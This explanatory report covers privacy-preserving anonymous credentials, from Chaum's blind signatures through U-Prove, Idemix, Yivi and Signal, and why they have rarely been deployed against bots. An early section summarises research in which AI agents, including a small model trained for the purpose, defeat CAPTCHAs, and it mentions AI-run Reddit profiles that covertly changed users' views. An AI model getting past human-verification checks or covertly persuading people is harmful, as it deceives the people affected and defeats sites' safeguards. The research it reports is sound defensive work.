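# Why privacy-preserving identity credentials have rarely been deployed, and what that means for telling people from bots

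## How an unlinkable credential works and why it is proposed against bots

An unlinkable credential is a digital credential that lets a person prove a fact, such as being over 18 or being a real human, without leaving a trail that links one use to the next. Researchers call it an anonymous credential. The cryptographer David Chaum described the idea in 1985, and other researchers worked out full designs in the early 2000s. Some 25 years later, in *Privacy-Preserving Authentication*, Slamanig (2025) still finds no widespread deployment. Interest has revived because websites need to limit the number of accounts run by bots, and the usual methods either let bots through or ask people who they are.

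### Puzzles, detectors and identity papers

When a site lets anyone open an account, one person can open thousands and use them to flood a discussion, fake a majority, or return under a new name soon after a ban. The discussion site Reddit removes about 100,000 bot and spam accounts a day, according to Shopifreaks' *Reddit launches human verification for suspected bot accounts* (2026). The usual defence is the CAPTCHA, a small puzzle that visitors must solve before signing up, such as reading distorted letters or clicking every photograph that shows a bus. It depends on the puzzle being "easy for humans, hard for computers", as *aCAPTCHA* (2026) puts it.

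The second half of that premise has quickly weakened. In May 2025, the best AI agents in *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), a benchmark with 20 kinds of interactive puzzle, trailed humans by 53.3 percentage points. In September 2026, *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reported results on 4,000 new puzzles of the same 20 kinds. Humans solved 94.1% of them, and three commercial models solved between 49% and 69%. The result for a small open model matters more to a website owner, since anyone can download and train such a model. It solved 11.4% at first. Training on worked solutions, and then by trial and error, raised that to about 71%, or 86% with five attempts at each puzzle.

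Other tests give more mixed results. In *HLL*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on ten families of CAPTCHA. The best model averaged 90%, and the other seven averaged between 9% and 74%. Scores dropped when the page around the puzzle was cluttered, or when a right answer counted only if it came with a plausible record of clicks and drags. Those were laboratory puzzles, but in *Robot Visions*, Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026) tested free models, running on an ordinary laptop, on live websites that use Google's reCAPTCHA, the most common visual CAPTCHA. They got through 92.6% of 500 sessions.

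CAPTCHAs do sometimes still stop AI agents. Capelouto (2026), in *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too*, reported that a CAPTCHA had stumped a bot in a security report by the AI company Anthropic. Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, reproduces an account of the transcript. In it, a Claude model that Anthropic restricts access to because it is so powerful went over the same few images, looking for the odd shape out, until the challenge expired. In a more systematic study, *CaptchaAgent*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that agents still have trouble with exact counting, continuous geometry and steps in a fixed order, and they recommend that designers build on those weaknesses.

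That might help for a while, but it would also burden human visitors, who already fail about one puzzle in seventeen in the test by Zhang and colleagues. Attackers don't need a perfect solver either, because failed attempts cost little. Long before AI could read the pictures, bots could pass a CAPTCHA to a paid human for a fraction of a cent, as Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) point out in *Personhood credentials*. CAPTCHAs have always mainly raised the cost of an attack rather than prevented it, and AI has lowered that cost.

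A site can also watch how visitors behave. reCAPTCHA already scores each browser on its cookies, its history and the standing of any Google account it carries, and a visitor with a good score may never see a puzzle. This reduces privacy, since the people Google has the most data on pass most easily. It can also miss bots. Fortune (2026) reported in July that detection systems measure only traffic that identifies itself as automated or matches a known signature, which leaves out agents that browse as a person would. Human readers are no better at spotting bots. Social Media Today reported that in 2025 AI-run profiles on Reddit changed users' minds on controversial subjects more effectively than humans did. The users were not told that they were arguing with bots.

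The remaining option is to ask for proof of identity, such as a selfie with a matching driving licence. Adler and colleagues object that this check collects far more than the site needs, because it establishes who the visitor is when the site only needs to know that the visitor is a person. They add that AI can now fake the pictures. The site, or the contractor it hires, also ends up with a record that ties a legal name to an account, which Reddit has said it wants to avoid. On 25 March 2026, its chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced human checks for selected accounts (PPC Land, 2026). TechSpot quotes him as saying the aim is to confirm that "there is a person behind the account, not who that person is". An unlinkable credential is a cryptographic way to do this.

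### Three roles and a signed list

In a credential system, an issuer grants a credential to a holder, who keeps it and shows it to a verifier, the site or service that checks it. For example, the issuer might be a licensing office, the holder a driver, and the verifier a social network. Each use of the credential with a verifier is called a presentation.

A credential is trustworthy because it carries the issuer's digital signature, a number that the issuer computes from the document with a secret key and that anyone can check with the matching public key. If the office signs a file with the driver's name, address and date of birth, the driver has to show the whole file, because the signature can't be checked against only part of it. Salted hashes let the driver show one fact at a time. A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length, and nobody can run it backwards. The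 issuer attaches a random string, the salt, to each fact, hashes each fact together with its salt, and signs the list of hashes. The holder keeps the facts and the salts. To prove an age, the holder sends the signed list plus one fact ("over 18: yes") with its salt. The verifier hashes the two together, finds the result on the list and checks the signature. The other entries look like random strings. Without salts, a verifier could work out a hidden date of birth by hashing all of the roughly 36,500 dates in a century, which would take a computer only a moment, and looking for a match on the list.

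Showing some facts and withholding the rest in this way is called selective disclosure. The holder is still easy to track, because the signature and the list of hashes are identical at every presentation and so work as a serial number. A pharmacy and a dating site that each learned only "over 18" can compare their logs, find the same signature in both and conclude that they have the same customer. The issuer knows whose signature it is and can supply the name.

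An issuer could give the holder fifty copies of a credential, each with fresh salts and a fresh signature, and let the holder use each copy once. A pharmacy and a dating site would then have no matching salts or signatures with which to link the holder's visits. But if the issuer keeps a record of the copies, it can recognise each one in a verifier's logs.

### Unlinkable against whom?

So the word "unlinkable" means little until someone specifies who is trying to do the linking. Slamanig separates the cases:

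- Verifiers compare their records with one another, or one verifier compares two visits. Unlinkability here means that they cannot tell one returning person from two different people.
- The issuer tries to learn where its credentials go. Logging in to other sites through a Google account fails this test outright, because Google creates a fresh token for each login and sees every destination.
- Issuer and verifiers collude, pooling everything they have. This is the strongest version, and Slamanig calls it the more realistic one.

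The fifty copies pass the first two tests and fail the last. Reddit's stated policy leaves a similar gap. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* quotes Huffman's promise that no system Reddit uses will expose a user's real identity to Reddit, or the user's Reddit name and activity to a third party. Reddit could keep that promise while it and the third party each hold records that would identify every user if joined, and joining them need not involve bad faith by either company. Adler and colleagues worry about governments in particular, because a state that issues the credentials may also have the power to make a site turn over its records.

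Even the strongest version has limits that cryptography cannot remove. A holder is hidden only among the people who could have made the same presentation, known as the anonymity set. Proving only that one is over 18 leaves millions of candidates, but disclosing a postcode, a profession and an exact birthday may leave just one. A site may also recognise a visitor by network address or browser settings, which the credential does not hide.

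### Signing something unseen

Chaum used blind signatures to defeat collusion. The issuer signs a message it cannot see, so it has no record of the message to look up later.

The method is easiest to follow with the RSA signature scheme and very small numbers. The issuer publishes n = 55 and e = 3 and keeps d = 27 secret. All arithmetic is modulo 55, so only the remainder after division by 55 is kept. The issuer signs a number by raising it to the 27th power, and anyone can check the signature by cubing it, which gives back the original number. This works because 55 = 5 × 11, and 3 × 27 = 81 leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 4 × 10.

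1. The holder wants a signature on the message 7 and picks a random blinding factor, 3. The holder cubes the factor to get 27 and multiplies: 7 × 27 = 189, which is 24 modulo 55. The issuer sees only 24.
2. The issuer raises 24 to the 27th power, gets 29 and returns it.
3. The holder divides out the blinding factor. Dividing by 3 modulo 55 means multiplying by 37, since 3 × 37 = 111, which is 1. So 29 × 37 = 1,073, which is 28.
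4. Anyone can now check that 28 is a valid signature on 7: 28 cubed is 21,952, which is 7 modulo 55.

The issuer raised 7 × 3³ to the 27th power, which gives 7²⁷ × 3⁸¹. Since 3⁸¹ equals 3 modulo 55, dividing by 3 leaves 7²⁷, the signature the issuer would have made if it had seen the 7.

Suppose the issuer records that it received 24 and returned 29, and later sees the message 7 with the signature 28 in a verifier's log. It cannot tell whether the pair came from that session. A holder with the message 2 and the blinding factor 23 would also have sent 24 and received 29, then unblinded it to 18, a valid signature on 2. With the right blinding factor, the record fits either message equally well. More computing power would not help the issuer, because the record contains no information about which message was signed.

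In a real system, n has more than 600 digits, and the holder hashes the message before blinding it. Without the hash, anyone could pick a number, cube it and present the result as a signed message. The message is a long random serial number. The verifier checks the signature, stores the serial number and refuses it the next time. Privacy Pass, a protocol that lets people skip CAPTCHAs, uses blind signatures in this way.

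However, each signature can be used only once, so a frequent visitor needs a steady supply. A signature on a random number also shows almost nothing except that the issuer was willing to sign it. It does not let someone use a driving licence to prove their age at one site and their residence at another.

### One credential, many presentations

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For example, a holder can prove that they have a particular issuer's signature on a set of facts, and that the birth date among those facts is at least 18 years ago. The signature stays on the holder's device, whereas with the salted list the holder had to send it to every verifier.

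A person can prove possession of a secret number without showing it, and many such proofs take three steps. The holder picks a fresh random number and sends a value computed from it, which commits the holder to that number. The verifier answers with an unpredictable challenge. The holder then sends a reply computed from the secret, the challenge and the random number, and the verifier checks the reply with a public equation. A cheat without the secret could pass only by guessing the challenge in advance and rigging the first message to suit it. The verifier learns nothing about the secret, because anyone without it could write a flawless record of the exchange by choosing the challenge first, so a genuine record cannot contain information about it. In practice, the holder's device usually derives the challenge by hashing its first message, so that the whole proof fits into a single transmission.

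Because the random number is new each time, two presentations of the same credential share only what the holder chose to state. Even if the issuer keeps every signature it makes, none of them appears in any verifier's log, so combining the issuer's records with the verifiers' doesn't help link a presentation to a credential.

If a site can't tell when the same credential is used again, one person can open a thousand accounts with it, so designers have to add limits on repeated use where this matters. For a site that wants one account per person, the natural limit is a service-specific pseudonym, an identifier that is always the same for one person at one service and that nobody can match to that person's identifiers at other services.

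The construction needs one extra ingredient, a secret key inside the credential. The holder chooses the key, and the issuer signs it blindly along with everything else. When the holder signs up somewhere, the device feeds the key and the service's name into a function whose output looks random:

pseudonym = F(secret key, service name)

The same key and service name always give the same output, so a second attempt to register at the forum produces the pseudonym that the forum already has on file. A different service's name gives an output with no visible relation to the first. With the pseudonym, the holder sends a zero-knowledge proof that it was computed correctly from a key that the issuer signed. Without that proof, a spammer could make up a new pseudonym for every account. Blind signing hides the keys from the issuer, which could otherwise compute F for every customer and service name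 and identify the person behind each pseudonym.

### The personhood credential

Adler and 31 co-authors from AI companies, universities and civil-society organisations combined these parts into a "personhood credential", which shows that its holder is a real person and reveals nothing else. They argued that AI makes the credential worth deploying, and set two requirements for it.

The first is a credential limit, meaning that an issuer gives at most one credential to each eligible person. The issuer has to check at enrolment whether it has served this person before, and the credential has to expire or require renewed proof periodically, so that a stolen or sold one loses its value. The check need not involve biometrics; a state could, for example, offer one credential to each holder of a tax number. The limit applies per issuer, not worldwide. The proposal is for several issuers to coexist,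 so that no single body decides who counts as a person online, even though someone could then hold a handful of credentials. A site that recognises five issuers would have to tolerate up to five accounts from one determined person.

The second requirement is unlinkable pseudonymity. The holder uses a different pseudonym with each service. Even if issuers and services collude, the issuer cannot trace what the holder does, and services cannot connect one person's pseudonyms. The definition therefore requires the strongest of Slamanig's cases, and keeping the checking company and the website apart, as Reddit promises to do, would not be enough to meet it.

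The design relies on two things its proposers believe AI cannot do, rather than on a test that machines are supposed to fail: appear in the physical world as a person and break modern cryptography. Presenting a valid credential therefore shows that some human once enrolled, but not that a human is at the keyboard now.

A credential that keeps a person's activity on different services unlinkable may still allow their activity within one service to be linked. A site that only needs to check that a visitor is a person can ask for a proof without a pseudonym, and then even two visits by the same person can't be linked. A site that needs to limit each person to one account, or to make a ban last, needs a pseudonym, which links everything the person does under it. If someone's forum posts over three years mention a home town, an employer and an unusual illness, a reader may be able to work out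 their name without the issuer's help.

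## What has been built since the 1980s and what became of it

### Chaum's design and DigiCash

Chaum's original proposal already contained something close to a personhood credential. In *Security Without Identification*, Chaum (1985) warned of a "dossier society" in which organisations would match their records on a person by name, birth date or number. He proposed that people carry a computer about the size of a calculator and use a different pseudonym with each shop, bank and agency.

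Chaum explained the credentials using an analogy with paper and envelopes. A person writes all their pseudonyms on one slip, each in a zone reserved for one organisation. They seal the slip and a sheet of carbon paper in an envelope whose window shows only the pseudonym they use with, say, a university. The university stamps a repeating pattern across the envelope, and the carbon paper copies it onto the slip. The person then puts the slip in a new envelope, whose window shows an employer only the pseudonym they use there and part of the university's pattern. The employer learns that the applicant has a degree but can't find the applicant's file at the university. Chaum said the digital version would keep pseudonyms unlinkable even if every organisation conspired and tapped every communication line.

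A person could still fill in two slips and pass as two people. To prevent this, Chaum added an "is-a-person" organisation, which would take a thumbprint, check that it was not already on file, and sign one slip per person without seeing the pseudonyms. Other organisations would refuse any slip without that signature. He thought the thumbprint file would pose little danger because the organisation could not connect a print with anything the person did. Adler and colleagues also asked for one credential per person and pseudonyms that nobody can match, 39 years later.

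Payments were the part of the design that reached the market. Chaum founded DigiCash in Amsterdam around 1990 and licensed its digital coins, called eCash, to banks. The customer's software generated a random serial number, and the bank signed it without seeing it. When the customer spent the coin, the shop's software checked with the bank that the signature was valid and the serial number unused. The bank therefore acted as both issuer and verifier, and a shop could take a customer's coins only if it had an account at the same bank.

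Banks in Europe, Australia, Japan and the United States ran pilots of DigiCash's eCash. American Banker's *Digicash Idea Finds New Life in More Flexible eCash* gives a total of 30,000 active accounts and 300 online merchants, though some banks had restricted who could join. The only American licensee, Mark Twain Bank of St. Louis, had 5,000 eCash customers. Together they held less than $100,000, according to American Banker's *Electronic Commerce*, or an average of under $20 each. The bank's new owner closed the trial in September 1998, and DigiCash filed for bankruptcy two months later, after most online shoppers had settled on credit cards.

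A new company, eCash Technologies, bought the software and 16 patents in 1999. The company let customers and merchants use different banks and made anonymity optional. Its chief executive predicted more than five million users within a year. Deutsche Bank took eCash past the pilot stage in early 2000, offering an account to each new customer of one of its credit cards.

An eCash coin proved only that a bank had issued it and that nobody had spent it before. DigiCash therefore tested whether people wanted unlinkable payments rather than unlinkable identity. Much larger companies tried identity next.

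### U-Prove and CardSpace

The cryptographer Stefan Brands developed a version of the blind signature that could carry facts about the holder. In his scheme, later named U-Prove, the issuer sees the facts it certifies but not the finished token's public key or signature. The issuer therefore can't recognise the token in a verifier's log unless the facts the holder disclosed identify them.

But each U-Prove token has one public key and one signature, so two sites that receive the same token can tell they have the same visitor. The remedy is to issue tokens in batches and use each one once, like the fifty copies of a credential described earlier, except that the issuer can't trace these. Pomcor's *Pros and Cons of U-Prove for NSTIC*, a critique from a security company, called this impractical on the web because there are millions of sites, a device can run out of tokens, and it can't always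 tell whether two web addresses belong to one organisation. Christian Paquin, who worked on U-Prove at Microsoft, replied in a comment that renewable batches had proved practical in Microsoft's trials.

Brands's work attracted companies early on. Microsoft's *U-Prove Technology Overview* (2010) lists proofs of concept and pilots for electronic cash with Siemens, Nokia, the Dutch telephone company KPN and DigiCash, among others. In early 2008, Microsoft bought the technology from Credentica, Brands's company in Montreal, and hired him and his team. In its announcement, Microsoft said it planned to build U-Prove into Windows CardSpace.

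CardSpace was a Windows program for logging in to websites. The user picked a card on the screen instead of typing a password, and the program passed the site claims such as a name and an email address, which another organisation could vouch for. CardSpace offered U-Prove a way onto ordinary computers, since few people would install a cryptographic wallet for its own sake.

Microsoft released a preview in March 2010. As Waters (2010), in *RSA*, reported, it opened its patented algorithms for others to use, published code in two programming languages, and supplied test software that connected U-Prove to the next version of CardSpace. The accompanying demonstration had four steps:

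1. A student proved their identity to a university with the new German identity card.
2. The university issued a U-Prove student card to the student's computer.
3. The student showed an online bookshop that they were enrolled in computer science, and read a book free of charge.
4. The student left feedback on a university site, disclosing which classes they took but not who they were.

This demonstration represents the whole idea fairly well on a small scale, with a government, a university and a shop each accepting what another had certified, but it never went further. In February 2011, Microsoft announced in *Beyond Windows CardSpace* that it would not ship CardSpace 2.0. It said it had released the program to users before developers had the tools to make their sites ready for it. Ordinary claims-based login continued in products such as SharePoint and Office 365.

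After dropping CardSpace, Microsoft put its efforts behind U-Prove instead, with a new preview of a "U-Prove Agent", according to Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Kills CardSpace* (2011). But practitioners at a workshop a few years later spoke of "mixed signs" from Microsoft and of long periods in which nothing seemed to happen, according to Pyle's notes in *The State of Anonymous Credentials (discussion)*. The core scheme became part of an international standard in 2016, and Microsoft last updated the specifications in March 2023. The project's home page, Microsoft's *U-Prove*, lists code, awards and research papers, but no service that uses the technology.

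### Idemix and the European pilots

In 2001, Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya published a scheme that used zero-knowledge proofs to make a single credential reusable, which removed the need for batches. IBM built the scheme into a system called Idemix, short for Identity Mixer. To Slamanig's knowledge, it was the first working implementation of a credential that holders could present any number of times without making the presentations linkable.

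Idemix was fast enough for many uses by 2011. Pomcor's *After CardSpace, Microsoft Calls for Research on Passwords*, a collection of posts from that period, includes a report from an American government meeting where Gregory Neven, an IBM researcher, said that presenting a credential took less than a second on his laptop. But when Internet2, a networking consortium of American universities, tried to build on Idemix as part of a federal programme for online identity, the project leaders concluded that nobody could give it to an actual user. They had forty years' combined experience with digital certificate systems. Internet2's *Anonymous Credentials* describes code that ran only from the command line, where a script made about a dozen queries to various services and eventually printed "yes" or "no". It didn't work with a web browser and had no tools for creating or managing credentials.

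The same team also approached Microsoft about U-Prove, but the talks made little progress, which the team attributed to the complexity of Microsoft's organisation. IBM later offered Idemix to outside developers as a service on its cloud (Taft, 2015, *IBM Launches Identity Mixer to Protect Consumer Privacy*).

The European Union funded trials through its ABC4Trust project, which brought IBM and Microsoft together to put Idemix and U-Prove behind a common interface, publish the code, and run both technologies with real users. According to the project description on CORDIS, the EU's research database, nobody had yet successfully deployed any of these technologies because architectural guidance and practical experience were lacking.

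One of the two pilots was at Norrtullskolan, a secondary school in Söderhamn, Sweden. Before the pilot, pupils who wanted online counselling had to give their names so that the school could check they were entitled to it. The pilot gave each pupil credentials for details such as enrolment and date of birth, which let them talk to a counsellor under a pseudonym. CORDIS's *Protecting personal data in a secure online environment* reports that pupils seemed more willing to discuss their problems, but the article relies on the project coordinator's account and gives no measurements.

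The other pilot, at the University of Patras in Greece, addressed a problem with course evaluations. Honest opinions call for anonymity, but collecting them only from students who came to the lectures seems to require an attendance list. Students swiped a smart card at a device in the lecture room, and the card collected anonymous proofs of attendance. At the end of the semester, they could show that they had attended often enough and then rate the course without giving their names. The trial ran in two rounds, in 2013 and 2014. *User Acceptance Factors for Anonymous Credentials* describes itself as the first known study of what makes people accept this technology to be conducted within a real trial.

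But the evidence about users is thin. *Perceived ABC Trustworthiness*, a later paper on user attitudes, cites a study of 30 students from Patras. The pilots showed that pupils and students could use the technology. But in each pilot a single institution both issued and checked the credentials, so neither showed whether a second organisation would accept them, which was the harder part of Microsoft's demonstration. The coordinator, Kai Rannenberg, said that negotiations to build the pilots into larger systems were under way and that he expected more European public services to switch. Participants at the workshop that Pyle recorded described both pilots as proofs of concept.

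Those participants also described the hub systems that governments were building to meet the same need. In a hub system, a central service passes facts about people from the organisations that hold them to the agencies that want them. The hub can hide each side from the other, so an agency need not learn where a citizen's identity was checked, but the hub handles every login. An American official said that his programme's hub hid identities well but did not yet hide the facts passing through it. The British hub could read the facts, though it could not alter them.

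### Yivi and AnonCreds

Idemix's most durable use has been in the Netherlands, where Radboud University used it in a smart card called IRMA. IRMA later became a phone app, now named Yivi. The app stores credentials and lets the user choose which facts to show. It can also prove a statement about a fact, such as that the user is over 18, without showing the date of birth.

Yivi's *If the European Age Verification app launches today, it will be broken* says that Yivi has offered Idemix since its earliest releases and that people use it daily in Dutch healthcare, government and education. Unlinkable presentations are the default. Since 2025, users have also been able to turn a passport, identity card or driving licence into a Yivi credential. The phone reads the document's chip and sends the signed data to a Yivi server, which checks the government's signature and has the chip answer a challenge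 to show that it is not a copy. The server sees the holder's name and document number during this process, but it can't track where the holder later presents the credential, because the credential uses Idemix.

The developers wrote the post to persuade European governments to adopt Yivi instead of an EU app, and they don't say how many people use it. Slamanig independently lists Yivi as a real deployment of multi-use credentials, but also gives no number of users. We have good reason to believe that Yivi works and that several Dutch organisations accept it, but we can't tell whether it has ten thousand regular users or a million.

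AnonCreds, an open-source project under the Linux Foundation, also uses the signature scheme from Idemix. It was developed alongside Indy, a shared public ledger. An issuer can use such a ledger to publish its public keys, the kinds of facts its credentials contain, and the data needed to check revocation, so a verifier can look these up without contacting the issuer. The holder's personal data stays off the ledger. The AnonCreds developers plan to replace the Idemix scheme with a newer one, called BBS, in version 2.0.

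Slamanig reports that British Columbia has used multi-use unlinkable credentials in a project to support sustainable economic development, and that Aruba has used them for digital travel credentials. He does not say how many people or companies hold the credentials or how often anyone checks them. A government can start such a project by issuing credentials to a small group, so the two examples are stronger evidence of official interest than of wide use.

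### The systems that reached scale

Related cryptography has reached far more people, though most have never heard of it, and its largest deployments authenticate machines. Most modern computers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that stores keys and can sign reports on the state of the machine. A remote service may need to check that it is dealing with a genuine chip rather than software imitating one. If each chip proved this with its own fixed key, every service could recognise the machine on every visit. Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA) lets a chip prove that it is genuine without revealing which chip it is. Intel's Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID) does a similar job for SGX, a protected area inside some Intel processors.

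Slamanig calls DAA and EPID the biggest real-world uses of technology related to unlinkable credentials, present on billions of devices. He adds that they are not generally applicable, because they carry no facts about a person. The count covers devices that contain the function, and a computer can contain it for its whole life without any service ever requesting a proof. Slamanig gives no figure for how often DAA or EPID is used, so the count doesn't establish that either has billions of users.

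The messaging app Signal uses privacy-preserving credentials in its everyday service. Signal's server stores an encrypted membership list for each private group. When someone wants to read or change the group's details, the app proves to the server that its user is on the list, without revealing which member it is. Signal worked on the design with Microsoft Research, whose cryptographers had published a fast scheme for multi-use credentials of this type in 2013. The scheme is fast because checking a credential uses the issuer's secret key, which means that only the issuer can check it. This suits Signal, which both issues and checks its credentials, but it would not work for a driving licence, which strangers have to be able to verify.

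Meta's Anonymous Credential Service issues single-use tokens that let an app show Meta's servers that it passed an earlier check without revealing whose app it is. Meta published the code in 2022. Privacy Pass, the protocol for skipping CAPTCHAs, uses similar tokens, but the issuer and the website can be different organisations.

### What the successes have in common

The table sets the systems side by side. "No figure" means that no count of users or presentations was found.

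| System | Issuer | Verifier | What the holder proved | Known use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCash | Banks licensed by DigiCash | The same bank, when a shop asked | A coin was genuine and unspent | 30,000 accounts, 300 merchants | DigiCash bankrupt in 1998; successor made anonymity optional |
| CardSpace | Organisations vouching for a user | Websites | Claims such as an email address | No figure | Microsoft dropped version 2.0 in 2011 |
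| U-Prove | Any organisation, as planned | Any website, as planned | Chosen facts | Pilots, previews and demonstrations | Open code and a standard; no live service listed |
| Idemix | Any organisation | Any organisation | Chosen facts, or statements about them | No figure for IBM's own service | Passed into Yivi and AnonCreds |
| ABC4Trust, Söderhamn | A school | The school's counselling service | Enrolment, age | One school | Pilot only |
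| ABC4Trust, Patras | A university | Its course-evaluation system | Enough lectures attended | Two rounds; 30 students in one study | Pilot only |
| Yivi | Yivi, for passports and similar documents; others | Dutch healthcare, government and education | Chosen facts, or statements about them | Daily use, by its developers' account; no figure | Running |
| British Columbia and Aruba | Government projects | Not specified | Business and travel credentials | No figure | Listed as use cases in 2025 |
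| DAA | Makers of the chip or computer | Remote services | The chip is genuine | Billions of devices, together with EPID; no figure for use | Built into TPMs |
| EPID | Intel | Remote services | The processor is genuine | See DAA | Built into SGX |
| Signal private groups | Signal | Signal | The user belongs to the group | A feature of the app; no figure | Deployed |
| Meta's service | Meta | Meta | The app passed an earlier check | No figure | Deployed; code published |

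Unlinkable schemes spread where one organisation controlled most of the system and the credential revealed little about the person, but stalled where independent issuers and verifiers had to adopt them together. Signal controlled both its server and its app, so it could give everyone the feature with an update. DigiCash had to persuade a bank, then shops with accounts at that bank, and then customers who wanted to buy from those shops. Microsoft owned the operating system, but CardSpace was of no use until websites did extra work to support it.

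The successful systems also required very little of their users. A device obtains its DAA credential automatically, and the Signal app presents its credential automatically. Users of an identity wallet, by contrast, have to install it, fill it with credentials and open it at the right moment.

The large systems are each controlled by one organisation and use credentials that contain little information about the holder. Because they have both features, their success can't show which matters more. Two of the failures help to separate them. An eCash coin contained no information about its owner, but many parties had to join and the system stalled, which suggests that limiting the information is not enough. In the ABC4Trust pilots, a single institution controlled everything and the credentials did contain facts about people. The pilots ran as intended but didn't spread, so control by one organisation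 seems to make a launch easier but doesn't ensure wider adoption. There are only about a dozen cases, and they differ in many other ways, so the pattern still needs explaining.

Many companies make Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs), the chips that support Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA), so no single company controls the system. But each chip maker could add DAA by following a shared specification, without waiting for any website to agree to use it. That is enough to put the code into a billion machines, but it doesn't show that independent verifiers will ask for the proof, which is where U-Prove and CardSpace failed.

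Yivi is the main exception to the pattern, under which it should have stalled years ago. Its credentials carry facts about people, including facts from their passports, and organisations in three sectors accept them.

Yivi may have been adopted partly because its developers supply much of what other systems left to their partners. They provide the wallet and the software around it, and for passports they also provide the issuer. The Dutch state doesn't have to issue anything new, because Yivi's server relies on the signature already in the passport chip, so the developers only have to persuade verifiers. But the wallet was in production before the passport feature was added in 2025, so earlier adopters must have had other reasons.

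Yivi has also added a second credential format, SD-JWT, which uses the salted hashes described earlier and lacks the unlinkability of Idemix. Any future count of Yivi's users would therefore have to separate the two formats to show how many people use unlinkable credentials. For now, Yivi is good evidence that independent organisations in one country can adopt unlinkable credentials and keep using them, but it gives little evidence of how far adoption can grow.

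## The view that sites, issuers and users had little to gain

The simplest explanation for this record is that the organisations that would have paid for unlinkable credentials had little to gain from them. When Signal paid to develop private group credentials, it got a better product. A licensing office that made its driving licences unlinkable would also have to pay for the work, but the benefit would go to drivers, most of whom would not notice that they were protected from tracking.

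### Who pays and who benefits

*So Many Anonymous Credentials, So Little Adoption* (Moro, 2026) applies this argument to the new European identity wallets. Privacy benefits users and society, but the organisations that run the system pay for engineering, operation, audits and certification. The table compares the costs with what each party gets in return.

| Party | What it pays for | What it gains if the credential is unlinkable |
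|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Issuing, renewing and replacing credentials | Little; it can no longer see where they go |
| Wallet maker | Software, certification, support for people with several devices | A selling point, if users care |
| Verifier | Integration, keeping track of trusted issuers, retraining staff | Less personal data to protect |
| User | Time to install the wallet and learn to use it | Sites and issuers can't combine their records |
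| Society | Subsidies, where the state pays | Less surveillance |

Most of these costs come with any digital wallet, so the incentive argument is strongest as a comparison between a linkable wallet and an unlinkable one. An online wine shop can confirm that a customer is over 18 equally well from a list of salted hashes or a zero-knowledge proof, and it makes the same sale either way. The shop has almost no commercial reason to pay extra for the proof, except that it would hold slightly less data for thieves to steal.

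An organisation may even have a reason to avoid privacy-preserving proofs. According to Moro, linkable records let an organisation trace a fraud and pass the loss on to whoever is liable. Without them, it might have to absorb the loss or insure itself. Its security staff also rely on stable identifiers to spot fraud, so they would need new methods and training.

Moro worked these costs out from technical documents, not from interviews or company accounts. Other evidence about verifiers is just as thin. *Simply tell me how* (Crowder, Price and Groß, 2024) describes a survey of service providers that collected 20 responses from the 80 experts at a 2015 ABC4Trust meeting. Researchers seem to have asked users about unlinkable credentials much more often than websites, although this argument depends mainly on what websites want.

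### Free login and advertising

Websites also had a good alternative in the "log in with Google" button. REFEDS's *Incentives in Centralized and Decentralized Identity Systems*, from a forum for university login systems, points out that application providers need some data about their users but lose many of them during registration. The button eases both problems, because the visitor doesn't have to fill in a form and the site still gets a name and a working email address. In return, Google sees which site the person visited. An unlinkable credential therefore has to compete with a free product whose supplier benefits from the tracking that the credential would prevent.

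Advertising gives many sites a further reason to prefer identified users. Advertisers pay more to reach people they recognise, for example by matching an email address to a list of past customers. A site that accepts an unlinkable proof instead of an email address gives up that extra income. Bots may increase the premium for identified users, because advertisers don't want to pay to show advertisements to software, and a visitor with a verified name is both human and recognisable.

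However, advertising can explain only part of why these credentials were rarely deployed. A site can still profile what each person does there under a service-specific pseudonym, as *User Acceptance Factors for Anonymous Credentials* notes. The site loses only the ability to match that profile with records held elsewhere. That loss matters a lot to a free news site that sells advertising through a network, but much less to a bank, a pharmacy or a newspaper with paying subscribers, and most of those didn't adopt unlinkable credentials either.

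### Everyone waits for someone else

Even organisations that would benefit from a credential system may have good reason not to join first. Suppose the wine shop would have to spend $20,000 to accept a new credential, and would save 50 cents on an age check for each customer who used one.

1. The shop needs 40,000 such customers to recover its costs. If nobody holds the credential yet, it should wait.
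2. A customer needs half an hour to set up the wallet, which then saves a minute at each purchase. The customer needs 30 purchases to recover the time. If no shops accept the credential yet, the customer should wait too.
3. An issuer has to build and run its service before anyone can use it. If there are no customers or shops, it has no one to charge, so it should also wait.

Sites, issuers and users might all be better off if they all joined, but none of them gains by joining alone. Economists call this a two-sided market, because users and sites each value the system more when there are more of the other.

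The usual remedy is to let one group join free and charge the other. Payment card companies, for example, give customers free cards and charge shops a fee on each sale. An issuer of credentials could charge verifiers in the same way, but unlinkability makes billing harder because the issuer doesn't see the presentations. It would have to rely on verifiers to report their totals, or have them return used tokens, as shops returned eCash coins to the bank. The European wallets mostly avoid this problem because their funding, Moro writes, comes mainly from government subsidies and from fees that commercial verifiers pay when they join.

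Internet2 ran into the coordination problem when it tried to build on Idemix. The project team's report called the situation "a chicken and egg problem" and said of Microsoft and IBM, "The companies respond to markets and there is none." The two companies owned the necessary rights, but identity was a small part of their business, and their licence terms discouraged others. The team didn't expect open-source code to be enough, because people would not download and install it. Someone would have to build it into a product they already used, such as a browser.

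Ordinary login systems have had the same trouble. *Economic tussles in federated identity management* (2012), by Susan Landau and Tyler Moore, compares seven attempts to let people use a login from one organisation at another. It attributes the failures to conflicts of interest between the parties that the designers left unresolved. In a talk on the work, Moore and Landau (2012) listed the successes, including universities sharing library resources, researchers working with the American National Institutes of Health, and the insurer Aetna's medical billing. These organisations already did business with one another, so they had less need to wait for a market to form. *How to Succeed in Federated Identity Management* (2012), from the British education technology body Jisc, concludes that the user, the service and the organisation vouching for the user must all gain something.

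Most of those systems did not depend on unlinkable credentials. The coordination problem therefore helps explain why people have so few digital credentials of any kind, but it can't by itself explain why the ones that do get deployed are usually linkable.

The German identity card shows that giving people credentials is not enough to start a market for them. The government built a pseudonymous login function into the national card, so citizens received it with a document they were getting anyway. But *User Acceptance Factors* reports that participants in focus groups and interviews run by Marian Harbach and colleagues saw no added value in the function. They knew of no compelling services that used it and would have had to buy a card reader.

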